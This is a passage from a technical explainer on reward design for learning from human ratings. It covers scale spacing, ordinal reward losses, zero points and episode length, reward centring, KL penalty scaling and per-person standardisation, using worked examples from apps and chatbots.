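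If the happier town had the larger spread, we could reverse the ranking by stretching the bottom of the scale instead. Bond and Lang showed in a 2016 draft that when happiness follows a bell curve in each group, we can always reverse the ranking in this way unless the two groups have exactly the same spread, which real groups hardly ever do.

According to Bond and Lang, the answers to several well-known questions depend on whether researchers assume a bell curve for h or for its logarithm. One is whether Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods, made people happier. Another is whether men have become happier relative to women. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, using transformations they considered plausible. They also tested, and consistently rejected, the assumption that different groups turn their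 feelings into answers in the same way.

The same argument applies to an app that compares messages by mean mood rating. B's ratings are more spread out than A's, so stretching the top of the scale favours B and stretching the bottom favours A. The designer can't tell from the ratings alone which version of the scale is right.

### How unevenly people use scales

Bond and Lang's argument allows very uneven scales as well as slightly uneven ones. Kaiser and Vendrik, in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, replied with a simple test of whether relabelling the answers can reverse a result at all. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, then asked how uneven the scale would have to be to reverse a result.

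They measure unevenness with a number, C. They take the gaps between neighbouring scale points, rescale them to add up to 1, and divide their standard deviation by the largest standard deviation possible. For a scale with K points, this gives

C = √[ (K − 1) / (K − 2) × Σ (gap − 1/(K − 1))² ].

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when one gap covers the whole scale. Binarising gives a C of 1 wherever the cut-off is, so it is the most uneven conversion possible by this measure. Among the other uneven conversions in the table, C is 0.12 for the sigmoid, 0.26 for the hand-chosen values, 0.33 for tanh and 0.58 for clipping. C doesn't depend on where the large gaps are, so two conversions with the same C can favour different options.

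To find realistic values of C, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 578 people in the United States and 549 in the United Kingdom in April 2026. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then moved a slider for each possible answer along a line until the distances between the sliders matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random positions so that the screen wouldn't suggest a spacing. Participants first had to reproduce an uneven arrangement to show that they understood the task.

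The researchers' preferred estimate of the average C was 0.17, and it stayed between about 0.15 and 0.20 under different corrections and exclusions. Sliders left in their random starting positions would have given an average C of about 0.3. Around 36 percent of people said they had meant the spacing to be perfectly even, and roughly another third had a C below 0.2. Very few had a C above 0.5.

Other methods gave broadly similar results. In one, the researchers asked a random group of people to treat the scale as evenly spaced and compared their answers with those of people who weren't told to do this. This gave a C of 0.12. In another, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height. The average height at each rating shows how far apart the ratings are, and this gave a C of 0.14. Doing the same with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.

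People differed in where they put the larger gaps, with no clear pattern, so some of this unevenness should cancel out when an app averages ratings from many people. If so, a range of 0.15 to 0.20 is cautious for an app that uses the same conversion for everyone.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics articles of how wellbeing relates to factors such as income, age or a change in policy. For about 60 percent of the estimates, some increasing conversion of the scale would reverse the sign of the relationship. When the researchers allowed only plausible conversions, with a C of up to about 0.20, the share fell to 25 percent.

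About 81 percent of the estimates behind those percentages were for control variables that the articles never printed, so the percentages don't describe the articles' main findings. Plausible conversions reversed almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Estimates from natural experiments, randomised trials and policy reforms were also harder to reverse than estimates for personal characteristics. This is encouraging for designers who choose messages at random while they collect ratings.

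Bond and Lang also worried that people who give the same answer might differ in how happy they are. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people about life satisfaction on both a continuous scale and a scale with separate points, and got nearly identical estimates from the two. This suggests that differences within a category rarely matter much in practice.

The relative sizes of effects were much less stable than their directions. Across nine articles, the average estimated effect of unemployment was two to five times that of a one-unit rise in log household income under plausible conversions, and one to ten times under any increasing conversion. Based on a survey of 1.2 million Americans, it would take about $226,000 a year in extra income to make up for the lower wellbeing associated with unemployment, assuming even spacing. With a C of up to 0.20, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

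### Checking whether a reward depends on the spacing

Kaiser and Lepinteur developed their method for survey research, but a designer can use the same calculation to check a reward. The calculation requires the distribution of ratings for each action, preferably from a period when the app chose actions at random.

The designer first ranks the actions by mean rating. For each rival of the leading action, the next step is to compare the share of ratings above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. If the leading action is ahead or level every time, no increasing conversion can put the rival ahead. If the rival leads anywhere, the smallest C that would bring the two actions level is

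C* = |difference in mean rating| / [(highest rating − lowest rating) × √((K − 2) × V)].

K is again the number of scale points. V is the variance of the differences in shares, with one difference for each gap in the scale. (The formula fails if bringing the actions level would require a negative gap, in which case the designer has to search for C* numerically.)

For B minus A, the differences in shares are −0.45, −0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. Their variance is 0.25, and the difference in mean rating is 0.2, so

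C* = 0.2 / (4 × √(3 × 0.25)) = 0.058.

A and B tie when the scale points are given the values 0, 0.275, 0.55, 0.775 and 1. These values are almost evenly spaced, and their C of 0.058 is well below the 0.15 to 0.20 that Kaiser and Lepinteur found. A small departure from even spacing is therefore enough to erase B's lead. Collecting more ratings won't fix this, because the calculation already assumes that we know the distributions exactly.

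If B got a 5 with probability 0.75 instead of 0.55, C* would be 0.29, and B would still lead under any plausible spacing. C* would reach 0.20 at a probability of about 0.67.

When an action fails the check, the designer could ask users to place the scale points on a line, as Kaiser and Lepinteur did, or decide directly how many good afternoons make up for one bad one. The designer could also treat the two actions as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as cost.

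The spacing can change the size of a lead without changing the order. This matters when the learner weighs the reward against something else, such as a KL penalty. With even spacing on a scale from 0 to 1, the version of B that gets a 5 with probability 0.75 leads A by 0.25. A C of up to 0.20 allows a 3 to be worth anything from 0.33 to 0.67, so the lead can be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.42. If the reference policy sends A and B equally often and τ is 0.25, the best policy sends B 73 percent of the time with even spacing, and between 58 and 84 percent with the other spacings.

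The range of 0.15 to 0.20 is only a rough guide here, because it comes mainly from people rating their whole lives on an 11-point scale. People might space the points on a 5-point scale for text messages differently.

### Treating ratings as ordered classes

A designer can also treat "bad", "ok" and "good" as ordered classes with no fixed distances between them, which avoids assigning numbers to the ratings. White and colleagues did this with clips of simulated robots. Their reward model predicts a reward for each step in a clip, which gives the clip a predicted return.

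The method rescales the predicted returns with a min-max step, which is the linear conversion to 0 to 1 with the lowest and highest predictions as its ends:

rescaled return = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return).

This transformation is affine, so it preserves the order and relative distances of the predictions, but one extreme clip can push the others into a narrow part of the range. For example, returns of 2, 3, 4 and 10 become 0, 0.125, 0.25 and 1.

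White and colleagues then set the boundaries between classes so that each class contains as many clips as the person put in it. If someone rated two clips bad, five ok and three good, the method sorts the ten predictions from lowest to highest and puts one boundary halfway between the second and third and the other halfway between the seventh and eighth. At this stage, the clips in each class don't have to be the same ones the person put there.

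The loss, which training minimises, then pushes each clip towards the right class. If R is a clip's rescaled return, and a class has lower boundary L and upper boundary U, the model gives that class a probability proportional to

e^(−k (R − L)(R − U)),

where k is a constant that reflects how noisy the ratings are. The exponent is positive only when R is between the boundaries. With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.6 and k = 10, a clip with a return of 0.45 has a 23 percent probability of being rated bad, 57 percent of ok and 20 percent of good. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the class that the person actually chose, so it is 0.56 if the person chose ok.

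This removes the assumption of equal steps between ratings, but the loss introduces its own distances. White and colleagues say that a class's probability is highest when the predicted return is at the centre of the class, so training tends to gather clips there. Their formula does roughly this for the middle classes, but it pushes clips in the lowest and highest classes towards the ends of the scale. In the example above, a clip with a return at the centre of the bad class, 0.15, has a 70 percent probability of being rated bad, while a clip with a return of 0 has an 86 percent probability.

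White and colleagues tested the method with ratings they calculated from the robots' true rewards, using evenly spaced boundaries between classes. On a walking task, more classes helped, and five or six gave better results than comparisons between pairs of clips. On a task with a four-legged robot, two or three classes gave better results than comparisons, but adding more made performance worse. They suspect that evenly spaced boundaries suited this task poorly. If so, where people set the boundaries still matters when a designer treats ratings as classes.

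*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) removed the boundaries. Its method, R4, takes one clip from each class, predicts the clips' returns and ranks them from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its class number. For example, if a person rated three clips ok, good and bad (classes 1, 2 and 0) and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Exact ranks change in jumps, which makes gradual training impossible, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

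Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that place every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower class. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the model can represent the person's true reward function, and that the approximate ranks match the exact ones. Under these assumptions, training doesn't rule out the person's true reward function. White and colleagues' loss can rule it out, because it favours particular returns within each class.

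With simulated ratings, R4 led to faster learning or higher final returns than White and colleagues' method on all three tasks with a fixed set of clips. In six further tasks, the researchers collected simulated feedback during training and tested R4 against four other methods, three of which used comparisons. R4 learned faster than every other method in three of the six tasks and reached higher final returns in four. It also used its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of selecting clips, but when the researchers removed these in three tasks, it did about as well in two of them.

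They also tested R4 with eight people, who could choose how many classes to use and add new ones as they went, and who used between 4 and 12. With 100 ratings per person, policies trained with R4 reached an average final return of 1,410 on a hopping task, compared with 724 for White and colleagues' method. R4 also did better on a task in which a robot arm reached for a target.

Only six people rated the hopping task and seven rated the arm. The researchers had also told them which behaviours were better, for example that several hops in a row were better than one. People who rate a supportive text get no such guidance, so their ratings may be less orderly.

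### What remains once the rewards are added up

R4 assumes equal steps between classes only when people's ratings of the same clip vary. Kharyal and colleagues analysed this case, setting aside the effects of how R4 samples clips. They found that the loss is lowest when a clip's rank equals its average class number, and class numbers are evenly spaced. On a five-class scale numbered from 0 to 4, a clip that is always in class 2 has an average of 2, and a clip that is in class 4 with probability 0.55 and otherwise in class 0 has an average of 2.2. These are A and B again, and even spacing ranks B higher.

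A second difficulty arises when a policy is trained on the finished reward model, because the learner maximises mean return, which depends on the distances between returns as well as their order. A reward model that predicts returns of 0, 0.5 and 1 for a bad, an ok and a good clip has a perfect R4 loss, and so does one that predicts 0, 0.9 and 1. Suppose one policy always produces the ok clip, while a second produces the good clip with probability 0.55 and the bad clip otherwise. The second policy is better if the ok clip's return is 0.5 and worse if it is 0.9. R4's guarantee covers both reward models, so the ratings of these clips aren't enough to determine which policy is better. Which of the two reward models training produces may depend on details such as the network's starting weights.

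Adding up rewards over time can narrow the possible distances between them. If people put a clip with one long hop in a higher class than a clip with two short hops, the model has to assign the long hop more reward than the two short hops combined, ignoring discounting. With enough clips that combine the same movements in different ways, the order of the ratings can tell us a good deal about these distances. This only works if people judge a clip by roughly the sum of its parts, which they don't do when they mark a robot down heavily for one fall at the end.

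A supportive text usually gets one reward for the whole message, so it has no steps to compare in this way, but the system's designer still has to decide how much more reward a rating of 5 should earn than a 3.

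## When do the zero point and the size of the reward change what is learned?

After choosing the spacing between scale points, a designer still has to decide which rating earns a reward of zero and how large the rewards are. The two linear conversions differ in both, because the −1-to-1 reward is double the 0-to-1 reward, minus 1. They always rank two messages in the same order, but subtracting 1 can change how long a chatbot keeps a conversation going, and doubling the reward can change how often an app sends its better message.

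### When adding a constant is harmless

Adding a constant b to every reward raises every message's mean reward by b, so the shift does not change which message is best when the learner makes a single choice.

In an episode with N rewards, the shift adds b each time:

new return = old return + b × N.

Adding a constant b to every reward does not change the ranking of policies when all episodes have the same length. In a sixty-day course of daily messages, for example, every policy's return changes by 60b. If the policy affects how long the episode lasts, its mean return changes by b times its mean episode length, so a positive b favours policies that make episodes longer and a negative b favours policies that make them shorter. The same pattern holds with discounting, although the amounts differ.

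A user might rate every exchange with a chatbot 2 out of 5, and leave after either two exchanges or ten, depending on what the chatbot does.

| Reward | Each exchange | Two exchanges | Ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rating, 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Linear, 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear, −1 to 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −5 |

The learner will prolong this disappointing conversation under the first two rewards and cut it short under the third. An exchange that never happens adds nothing to the return, so the zero point determines how good an exchange must be to be worth having. Its rating must be above 1 if rewards run from 0 to 1, and above 3 if they run from −1 to 1.

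The choice of scale can also change which chatbot earns more reward when the ratings are higher. One chatbot might solve a problem in four exchanges, each rated 5, while another takes twelve exchanges, each rated 3. On the 0-to-1 scale, the slower chatbot earns more in total, 6 to 4, but on the −1-to-1 scale the faster one does, 4 to 0. The second scale isn't always better, though. Someone in distress might rate every exchange 2 and still be better off talking than leaving, and the second scale would reward the chatbot for driving them away. A designer can avoid the problem by asking for one rating of the whole session, so that the number of exchanges doesn't affect the total.

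The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, studied a method in which a second network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. The program's reward is usually either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log(D), which is always negative.

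A positive reward can teach the program to stall. Suppose it earns R for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other, and it is one step from finishing. If it finishes, it earns R and the episode ends. If it alternates between a wrong action and a right one forever, it earns

0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR / (1 − γ²),

where γ is the discount factor, the multiplier for each step of delay. Stalling earns more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62, and designers usually set it close to 1.

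A negative reward teaches the program to end the episode in any way it can. Jena and colleagues showed this in small grid worlds by fixing D at 0.5, so that the reward carried no information about the expert. The program still learned to complete the simpler tasks, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the negative rewards. Other tasks could end without success. In one, the program had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed. On tasks with these extra endings, programs with the negative reward learned poor policies.

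Such a bias can also make a learning method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the program can either keep moving between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method biased towards stopping early will do well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

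Rewards fitted to comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the zero point can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. One remedy is to give every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots. Another is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in a final state with a reward of 0, and include those steps in the training data. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be asking people whether they would rather have had an exchange or none at all.

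### What zero means when nobody answers

Software often records an unanswered rating prompt as 0. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0 is the reward for a rating of 1, so a missing rating counts as the worst possible rating. On the −1-to-1 scale, 0 is the reward for a rating of 3, so a missing rating counts as neutral and gets a higher reward than a rating of 2, which gets −0.5.

Moving the zero point can reverse a ranking even when the learner makes only one choice. Suppose everyone answers one message, half with a 2 and half with a 3, while only 20 percent of people answer a second message, all with a 2. If silence is coded as 0, the mean rewards on the 0-to-1 scale are 0.375 and 0.05, so the app learns to send the first message. On the −1-to-1 scale they are −0.25 and −0.10, so it learns to send the second, which most people ignore.

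The conversion between the two scales is affine, but the designer has applied it only to the answers. If silence is 0 on the first scale, it should be −1 on the second. It is safer to decide which rating silence stands for and then convert everything together. In this example, the ignored message wins if silence stands for a rating above 2.625. Scoring silence as 0 on the −1-to-1 scale made it equivalent to a rating of 3, although nobody chose that value.

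A designer can check whether the decision matters by coding silence first as a 1 and then as a 5. If the same message has the higher mean both times, it also wins with any value in between, because each mean changes in a straight line as the code changes. (This assumes that silence means the same thing for both messages.)

Skipping unanswered prompts, as Knox and Stone did, avoids having to assign a reward to silence when the system makes only a single choice, although the average is still biased if unhappy people answer less often. In a longer session, skipping does assign a reward, because leaving a silent exchange out of the sum has the same effect on the return as giving it a reward of 0.

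### Reward centring in tasks that never end

A shift in the reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still affect whether or how quickly a learner finds it. For example, suppose an app starts with an estimated reward of 0 for each of two messages, A and B, and always sends the one with the higher estimate. Everyone rates A 2 and B 5, and the app happens to try A first. On the 0-to-1 scale, A's estimate rises towards 0.25, which is above B's 0, so the app never tries B. On the −1-to-1 scale, A's estimate falls below 0, so the app switches to B.

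*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) treats shifting the reward by a constant as equivalent to changing the learner's starting estimates. Subtracting a constant makes untried actions look better than they are, which encourages exploration, and adding one makes them look worse. Most learners also try some actions at random, so they would eventually reach B.

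Starting estimates matter more in a continuing task, which has no episodes, such as messaging someone indefinitely through an app. Many methods for these tasks estimate the value of each situation, which is the expected discounted sum of all the rewards that follow it. If the discount factor is γ, adding b to every reward adds b + γb + γ²b + …, or b / (1 − γ), to every value. That is 10b when γ is 0.9 and 100b when γ is 0.99.

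Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, propose subtracting a running average from each reward. After each reward R, the learner updates its average R̄ by a small fraction β of the difference:

new R̄ = R̄ + β × (R − R̄).

If R̄ is 0.50, β is 0.01 and the next reward is 0.75, the learner trains on 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, and the average moves to 0.5025.

This helps because the value of a situation has a large part that is the same everywhere:

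value = average reward / (1 − γ) + relative value + a small error,

where the error disappears as γ approaches 1. Only the relative value matters for choosing actions. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three states in which one step earns 3 and the other two earn nothing, so the average reward is 1. With γ at 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A learner that starts from zero has to raise every estimate to about 100, and an error of 2 percent in one of them is as large as the biggest difference between the states. After centring, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

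The researchers tested centring with Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every situation. In one problem, the program accepted or rejected jobs for a set of busy servers and received larger rewards for higher-priority jobs. With γ at 0.999, the learned values were typically about 1,434 without centring and 0.51 with it. Only ordinary Q-learning did worse when γ was close to 1. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward substantially changed how well ordinary Q-learning performed during training but made little difference to the centred version. Three other simulated problems gave similar results.

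A simple running average works best when the learner follows the policy it is evaluating. If the learner trains on logs from an older version of the app, the average will reflect that version's rewards. Naik and colleagues therefore also tried updating the average from the errors in the learner's value predictions, which gave a more accurate estimate in such cases. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k / (1 − γ). This slows learning but doesn't necessarily prevent it, since a learner without centring in effect uses an average of zero.

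Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested the second version on larger problems with simulated robots and Atari games. Centring improved all five learning algorithms they tried, with large gains on many tasks and no loss on the rest. Long-term performance still fell as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centring, so designers still need to choose γ with care. Both sets of experiments used programmed rewards, which don't drift as human raters' standards do.

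Centring doesn't carry over directly to episodes, because subtracting an average shifts every reward, which can change which policy is best. Naik and colleagues give the example of a program that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. After centring, every step earns 0 and all routes are equally good, including one that never reaches the goal. In the chatbot example where the user rates every exchange 2, conversations of two and ten exchanges would both total 0 after centring.

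If a new session begins as soon as the last one ends, a designer could treat the sessions as one continuing task, and centring would then be safe. But this changes the objective, because rewards after the end of a session now count. Wan and colleagues trained simulated robots both on a continuing task and on separate episodes. In the continuing version, a robot that fell lost 10 points and went back to the start. Policies trained this way earned more in the continuing task than policies trained on separate episodes, by choosing actions that earned more but led to more frequent resets. A chatbot's user might not come back after a bad session, so assuming that another session will follow would understate the reward lost by driving someone away.

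### Subtracting a baseline

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, also subtract a number called a baseline. The update after an action a is

(return − baseline) × ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of the action and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to move the policy's settings to make that action more likely. If the baseline B₀ doesn't depend on the action, its average contribution is

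Σ π(a) × B₀ × ∇ log π(a) = B₀ × Σ ∇π(a) = B₀ × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline therefore has no effect on the average update, but a good one makes individual updates vary less.

For example, suppose the policy starts by sending the two original messages, the steady A and the more variable B, equally often, and its only parameter is the log-odds of sending B. On the 0-to-1 scale, the average update is 0.0125 towards B. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.525 does not change this average, but it cuts the variance of the update from 0.100 to 0.031.

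Centring the rewards and subtracting a baseline from the returns have different effects on the chatbot's sessions. With a reward of 0.25 per exchange, the return is 0.5 for a session of two exchanges and 2.5 for a session of ten. Subtracting a baseline of 1.5 changes these returns to −1 and 1, so the longer session's return is still 2 higher. Centring subtracts 0.25 from every exchange, which takes 0.5 from the shorter session's return and 2.5 from the longer one's, so both become 0.

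In continuing tasks, designers can use both a baseline and reward centring. The baseline usually comes from the learner's own value estimates, and Naik and colleagues point out that these estimates still contain the large offset unless the rewards are centred first.

### Reward size and the KL penalty

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c, so it doesn't change how policies rank, whatever the length of the episodes. It also makes the updates c times as large, which a designer can undo by dividing the learning rate by c. Scaling becomes a problem when the objective includes a term that doesn't scale with the reward.

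A KL penalty is one example. After scaling, the learner maximises

c × mean reward − τ × KL = c × (mean reward − (τ / c) × KL).

Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL coefficient by c. The two resulting objectives differ only by an overall factor of c, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

The best policy under a KL penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

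reference probability × e^(mean reward / τ).

On the 0-to-1 scale, A has a mean reward of 0.50 and B has 0.55. If the reference policy sends them equally often and τ is 0.1, the odds of sending B are e^(0.05 / 0.1), or 1.65 to 1, so the policy sends B about 62 percent of the time. On the −1-to-1 scale, the gap is 0.10 and the odds are e¹, or 2.72 to 1, so the policy sends B about 73 percent of the time. Subtracting 1 does not affect the odds, because it multiplies both weights by the same factor.

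| Reward | Gap between B and A | Share of B with τ = 0.1 | τ that keeps the share at 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 62% | 0.1 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.10 | 73% | 0.2 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.20 | 88% | 0.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 5 | over 99.9% | 10 |

The same value of τ can thus have a strong restraining effect or almost none, depending on the scale of the rewards. Someone who copies τ from another project also needs to know the scale of that project's rewards.

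### Fixed priors

Thompson sampling, a common method for bandit problems, depends on reward size in a similar way. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing its assumptions before it sees any data, and updates this distribution as rewards arrive. To choose an action, it draws a possible mean reward for each action from the distribution and takes the action with the highest draw, so it still sometimes tries actions it is unsure about.

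Consider a learner that estimates how much more reward B earns than A. Its prior for this difference is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it assumes that each observation of the difference has noise with standard deviation 1. After 99 observations that average 0.05, its updated distribution has mean 0.0495 and standard deviation 0.1. The learner sends B whenever a random draw from this distribution is positive, which happens 69 percent of the time. If we double the rewards but leave the assumptions alone, the mean doubles to 0.099 while the standard deviation stays at 0.1, and the learner sends B 84 percent of the time. With raw ratings from 1 to 5, it sends B 98 percent of the time. The learner explores much less, even though it has no more evidence. To prevent this, the designer has to scale the prior and the assumed noise along with the rewards.

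A constant added to every reward needn't change what is learned. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) presents a version of Thompson sampling for health apps that choose between sending a suggestion and doing nothing. The method divides the reward into a baseline, which is the reward expected without a suggestion, and the extra effect of the suggestion. The best action depends only on the extra effect, and adding a constant changes only the baseline.

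One way to estimate the effect of sending a suggestion is to multiply the reward by 1 − p if the app sent one and by −p if it didn't, where p is the probability of sending one. A constant b added to every reward then contributes p(1 − p)b − (1 − p)pb = 0 on average. However, a large constant makes individual estimates noisier, which can slow learning.

### Subtracting a cost from the reward

Some designers subtract a penalty from the reward for taking an action, for example to account for the annoyance of another notification. If a message adds 10 seconds to someone's toothbrushing and the penalty is 5, the reward for sending it is 5 higher than for staying silent. If the designer divides brushing times by 180 to get a reward from 0 to 1 but leaves the penalty at 5, the message adds only about 0.06 before the penalty, so the learner will stop sending it. The penalty can change which action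 is best because it applies to only one of them, unlike a constant added to every reward.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, describe a reward of this kind for Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. The plan was for a bandit algorithm to decide twice a day for 70 days whether to send each of about 72 people a message. The reward is

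reward = brushing quality − cost.

Quality is the number of seconds someone brushes, minus the seconds they press too hard, up to a maximum of 180. Sensors measure it, but the arithmetic would be the same for a rating.

The cost is there because too many messages can make people stop paying attention, and a bandit algorithm doesn't look ahead. An algorithm that did would send a message only if the immediate gain in quality exceeded the loss in future quality. Subtracting a cost gives the bandit a similar rule, which is to send a message only if

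mean quality with a message − mean quality without one > cost.

The cost therefore stands in for the future loss, and it has to be in the same units as quality.

In the 2022 plan, there is no penalty for not sending a message. Sending one carries a penalty of 100 if the person has been brushing well and has received messages at more than about half of recent opportunities. Another 100 is added if that share exceeds about 80 percent, however well they brush. When both apply, no message could be worth sending, because the penalty is 200 and brushing quality can't rise by more than 180. However, the algorithm fits a linear model to the rewards, so it would learn a more gradual version of these rules.

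Trella and colleagues chose the two values of 100 using simulations based on 13 people's brushing records. In every simulated setting, having no cost gave the worst results. This supports the cost less than it seems to, because nobody in those records had received any messages, and the researchers had to make up the messages' effects, including how people would tire of them. The simulated people also became less responsive under the same conditions that triggered the cost, so the cost was well matched to the simulation from the start.

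The Oralytics algorithm also used Thompson sampling with fixed assumptions expressed in seconds. Its prior for the effect of a message had a standard deviation of about 30 seconds, and its noise had a standard deviation of about 58. Suppose, in a simplified version with one effect for everyone and no cost, that messages add 5 seconds on average. After 1,000 decisions, half of them to send a message, the algorithm's calculated probability of sending one would be about 91 percent. If the researchers had divided quality by 180 and left the other settings alone, that probability would be 50.3 percent, so the algorithm would have learned almost nothing from the same data.

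Fixed bonuses have the same problem as fixed costs. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that reward each other for cooperating in games where each does better by being selfish. In one game, a fixed bonus must be at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If we multiply all the payoffs by 10, the bonus must be at least 10, although the game is otherwise unchanged. Altmann and colleagues instead base the bonuses on differences between the programs' rewards. These differences scale with the payoffs, and adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change them.

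### Running normalisation

Designers who don't know the right scale in advance often have the software estimate it during training. Stable-Baselines3, a popular reinforcement learning library, scales rewards using a running estimate of how much discounted returns vary. Other systems also subtract a running average, calculated either across all raters or separately for each one.

With running normalisation, the reward for a rating depends on earlier ratings. If ratings so far have averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a rating of 4 gives a reward of (4 − 3) / 1 = 1. Once the app has improved and ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same rating gives a reward of 0.

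Normalising each rating by the current mean and standard deviation can reverse a ranking if the app tries different messages at different times. Early on, when ratings average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, message A is rated 3 and gets a reward of 1. Later, when ratings average 4, message B is rated 4 and gets a reward of 0. A learner that averages these stored rewards will prefer A, although people rated B higher, because the two ratings went through different affine transformations.

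The effective strength of a KL penalty also changes during training. Suppose B's mean rating is 0.2 above A's, τ is 0.2 and the reference policy sends them equally often. If the ratings are divided by a standard deviation of 1, the best policy sends B 73 percent of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the gap in reward doubles and the share rises to 88 percent. A fixed penalty subtracted after normalisation would then count half as much relative to the ratings.

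One advantage of a running average is that it adjusts when human raters' standards change. If people become stricter and rate every message half a point lower, the average gradually falls to match. But it also falls when the messages get worse, because you can't tell the two apart from the ratings alone.

Storing the original ratings prevents the reversal between A and B. At each update, the software can convert all of them with the same average and standard deviation, so that a rating of 4 always gives a higher reward than a 3. The strength of the KL penalty will still change from one update to the next. Fixing the average and standard deviation after a pilot study keeps the penalty's strength constant too, but then the reward no longer adjusts if people's standards change.

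## Should each person's ratings be standardised separately?

Per-person standardisation uses the mean and standard deviation of each person's own ratings instead of those of everyone's ratings combined. The resulting rewards, called z-scores, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every person.

Standardising each person's ratings separately can be justified because people use rating scales differently. If one person rates almost everything 4 or 5 and another ranges from 1 to 5, the second person has more influence on which message has the higher average, even if both feel equally strongly. A message can also look better than it is if generous raters receive it more often. Per-person standardisation reduces both problems, and it increased the agreement between students' ratings of translations in a study by Kreutzer and colleagues.

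The argument against standardising each person's ratings separately is that people also differ in how much they benefit. Someone whose ratings swing between 1 and 5 may like extreme answers, or the messages may affect them more than they affect other people. Dividing by that person's standard deviation removes the extra spread in both cases.

### Two users who disagree

Suppose two users each rate two new messages, A and B.

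| | A | B | Average | Standard deviation | z-score for A | z-score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| User 2 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean of both users | 4.5 | 3.0 | | | 0 | 0 |

The raw means favour A by 4.5 to 3.0, but the z-scores tie because dividing by each user's standard deviation doubles user 1's preference for B and halves user 2's preference for A. Subtracting each user's average without dividing keeps A's lead at 1.5, with a mean of 0.75 for A and −0.75 for B.

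With only two messages, standardisation gives each user's preferred message a z-score of 1 and the other −1, however strong the preference, so the ratings become a majority vote. If a third user agrees with user 1, B wins by two votes to one, although A still has the higher raw mean (4.33 against 3.67). Standardisation can also magnify trivial differences. If someone who hardly cares rates four messages 3, 3, 3 and 4, the 4 gets a z-score of 1.73.

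To see why the ratings can't show whether A is really better, we can write each rating as

rating = offset + stretch × feeling,

where the offset and the stretch describe how a person uses the scale. User 1's ratings differ by 1 and user 2's by 4. If both users have the same stretch, user 2 gains four times as much from A as user 1 gains from B, and A is better on average. If user 2's stretch is four times user 1's, they gain equally and the tie is correct. If it is eight times user 1's, B is better. All three possibilities produce the same ratings. Collecting more ratings of A and B would measure the differences of 1 and 4 more precisely, but each is a stretch multiplied by a difference in feeling, and the ratings don't separate the two.

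This matters less in a large group than the example suggests, because differences in stretch cancel out if they are unrelated to which message people prefer and by how much. The raw mean then still favours the message that people benefit from more on average. Raw ratings mislead when, for instance, people who prefer B also tend to avoid extreme answers, but standardising misleads when people who prefer A tend to feel more strongly about the messages than people who prefer B. A designer has to judge which is more likely.

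### Finding a common yardstick

One way to separate stretch from feeling is to have everyone rate the same anchor items, such as three grey circles of different darkness. If user 1 places the circles at 40, 50 and 60 on a slider from 0 to 100, and user 2 places them at 20, 50 and 80, user 2's stretch appears to be three times as large. Dividing user 2's preference for A by 3 gives 4/3, or about 1.33, in user 1's units. User 1's preference for B is 1, so A is slightly better.

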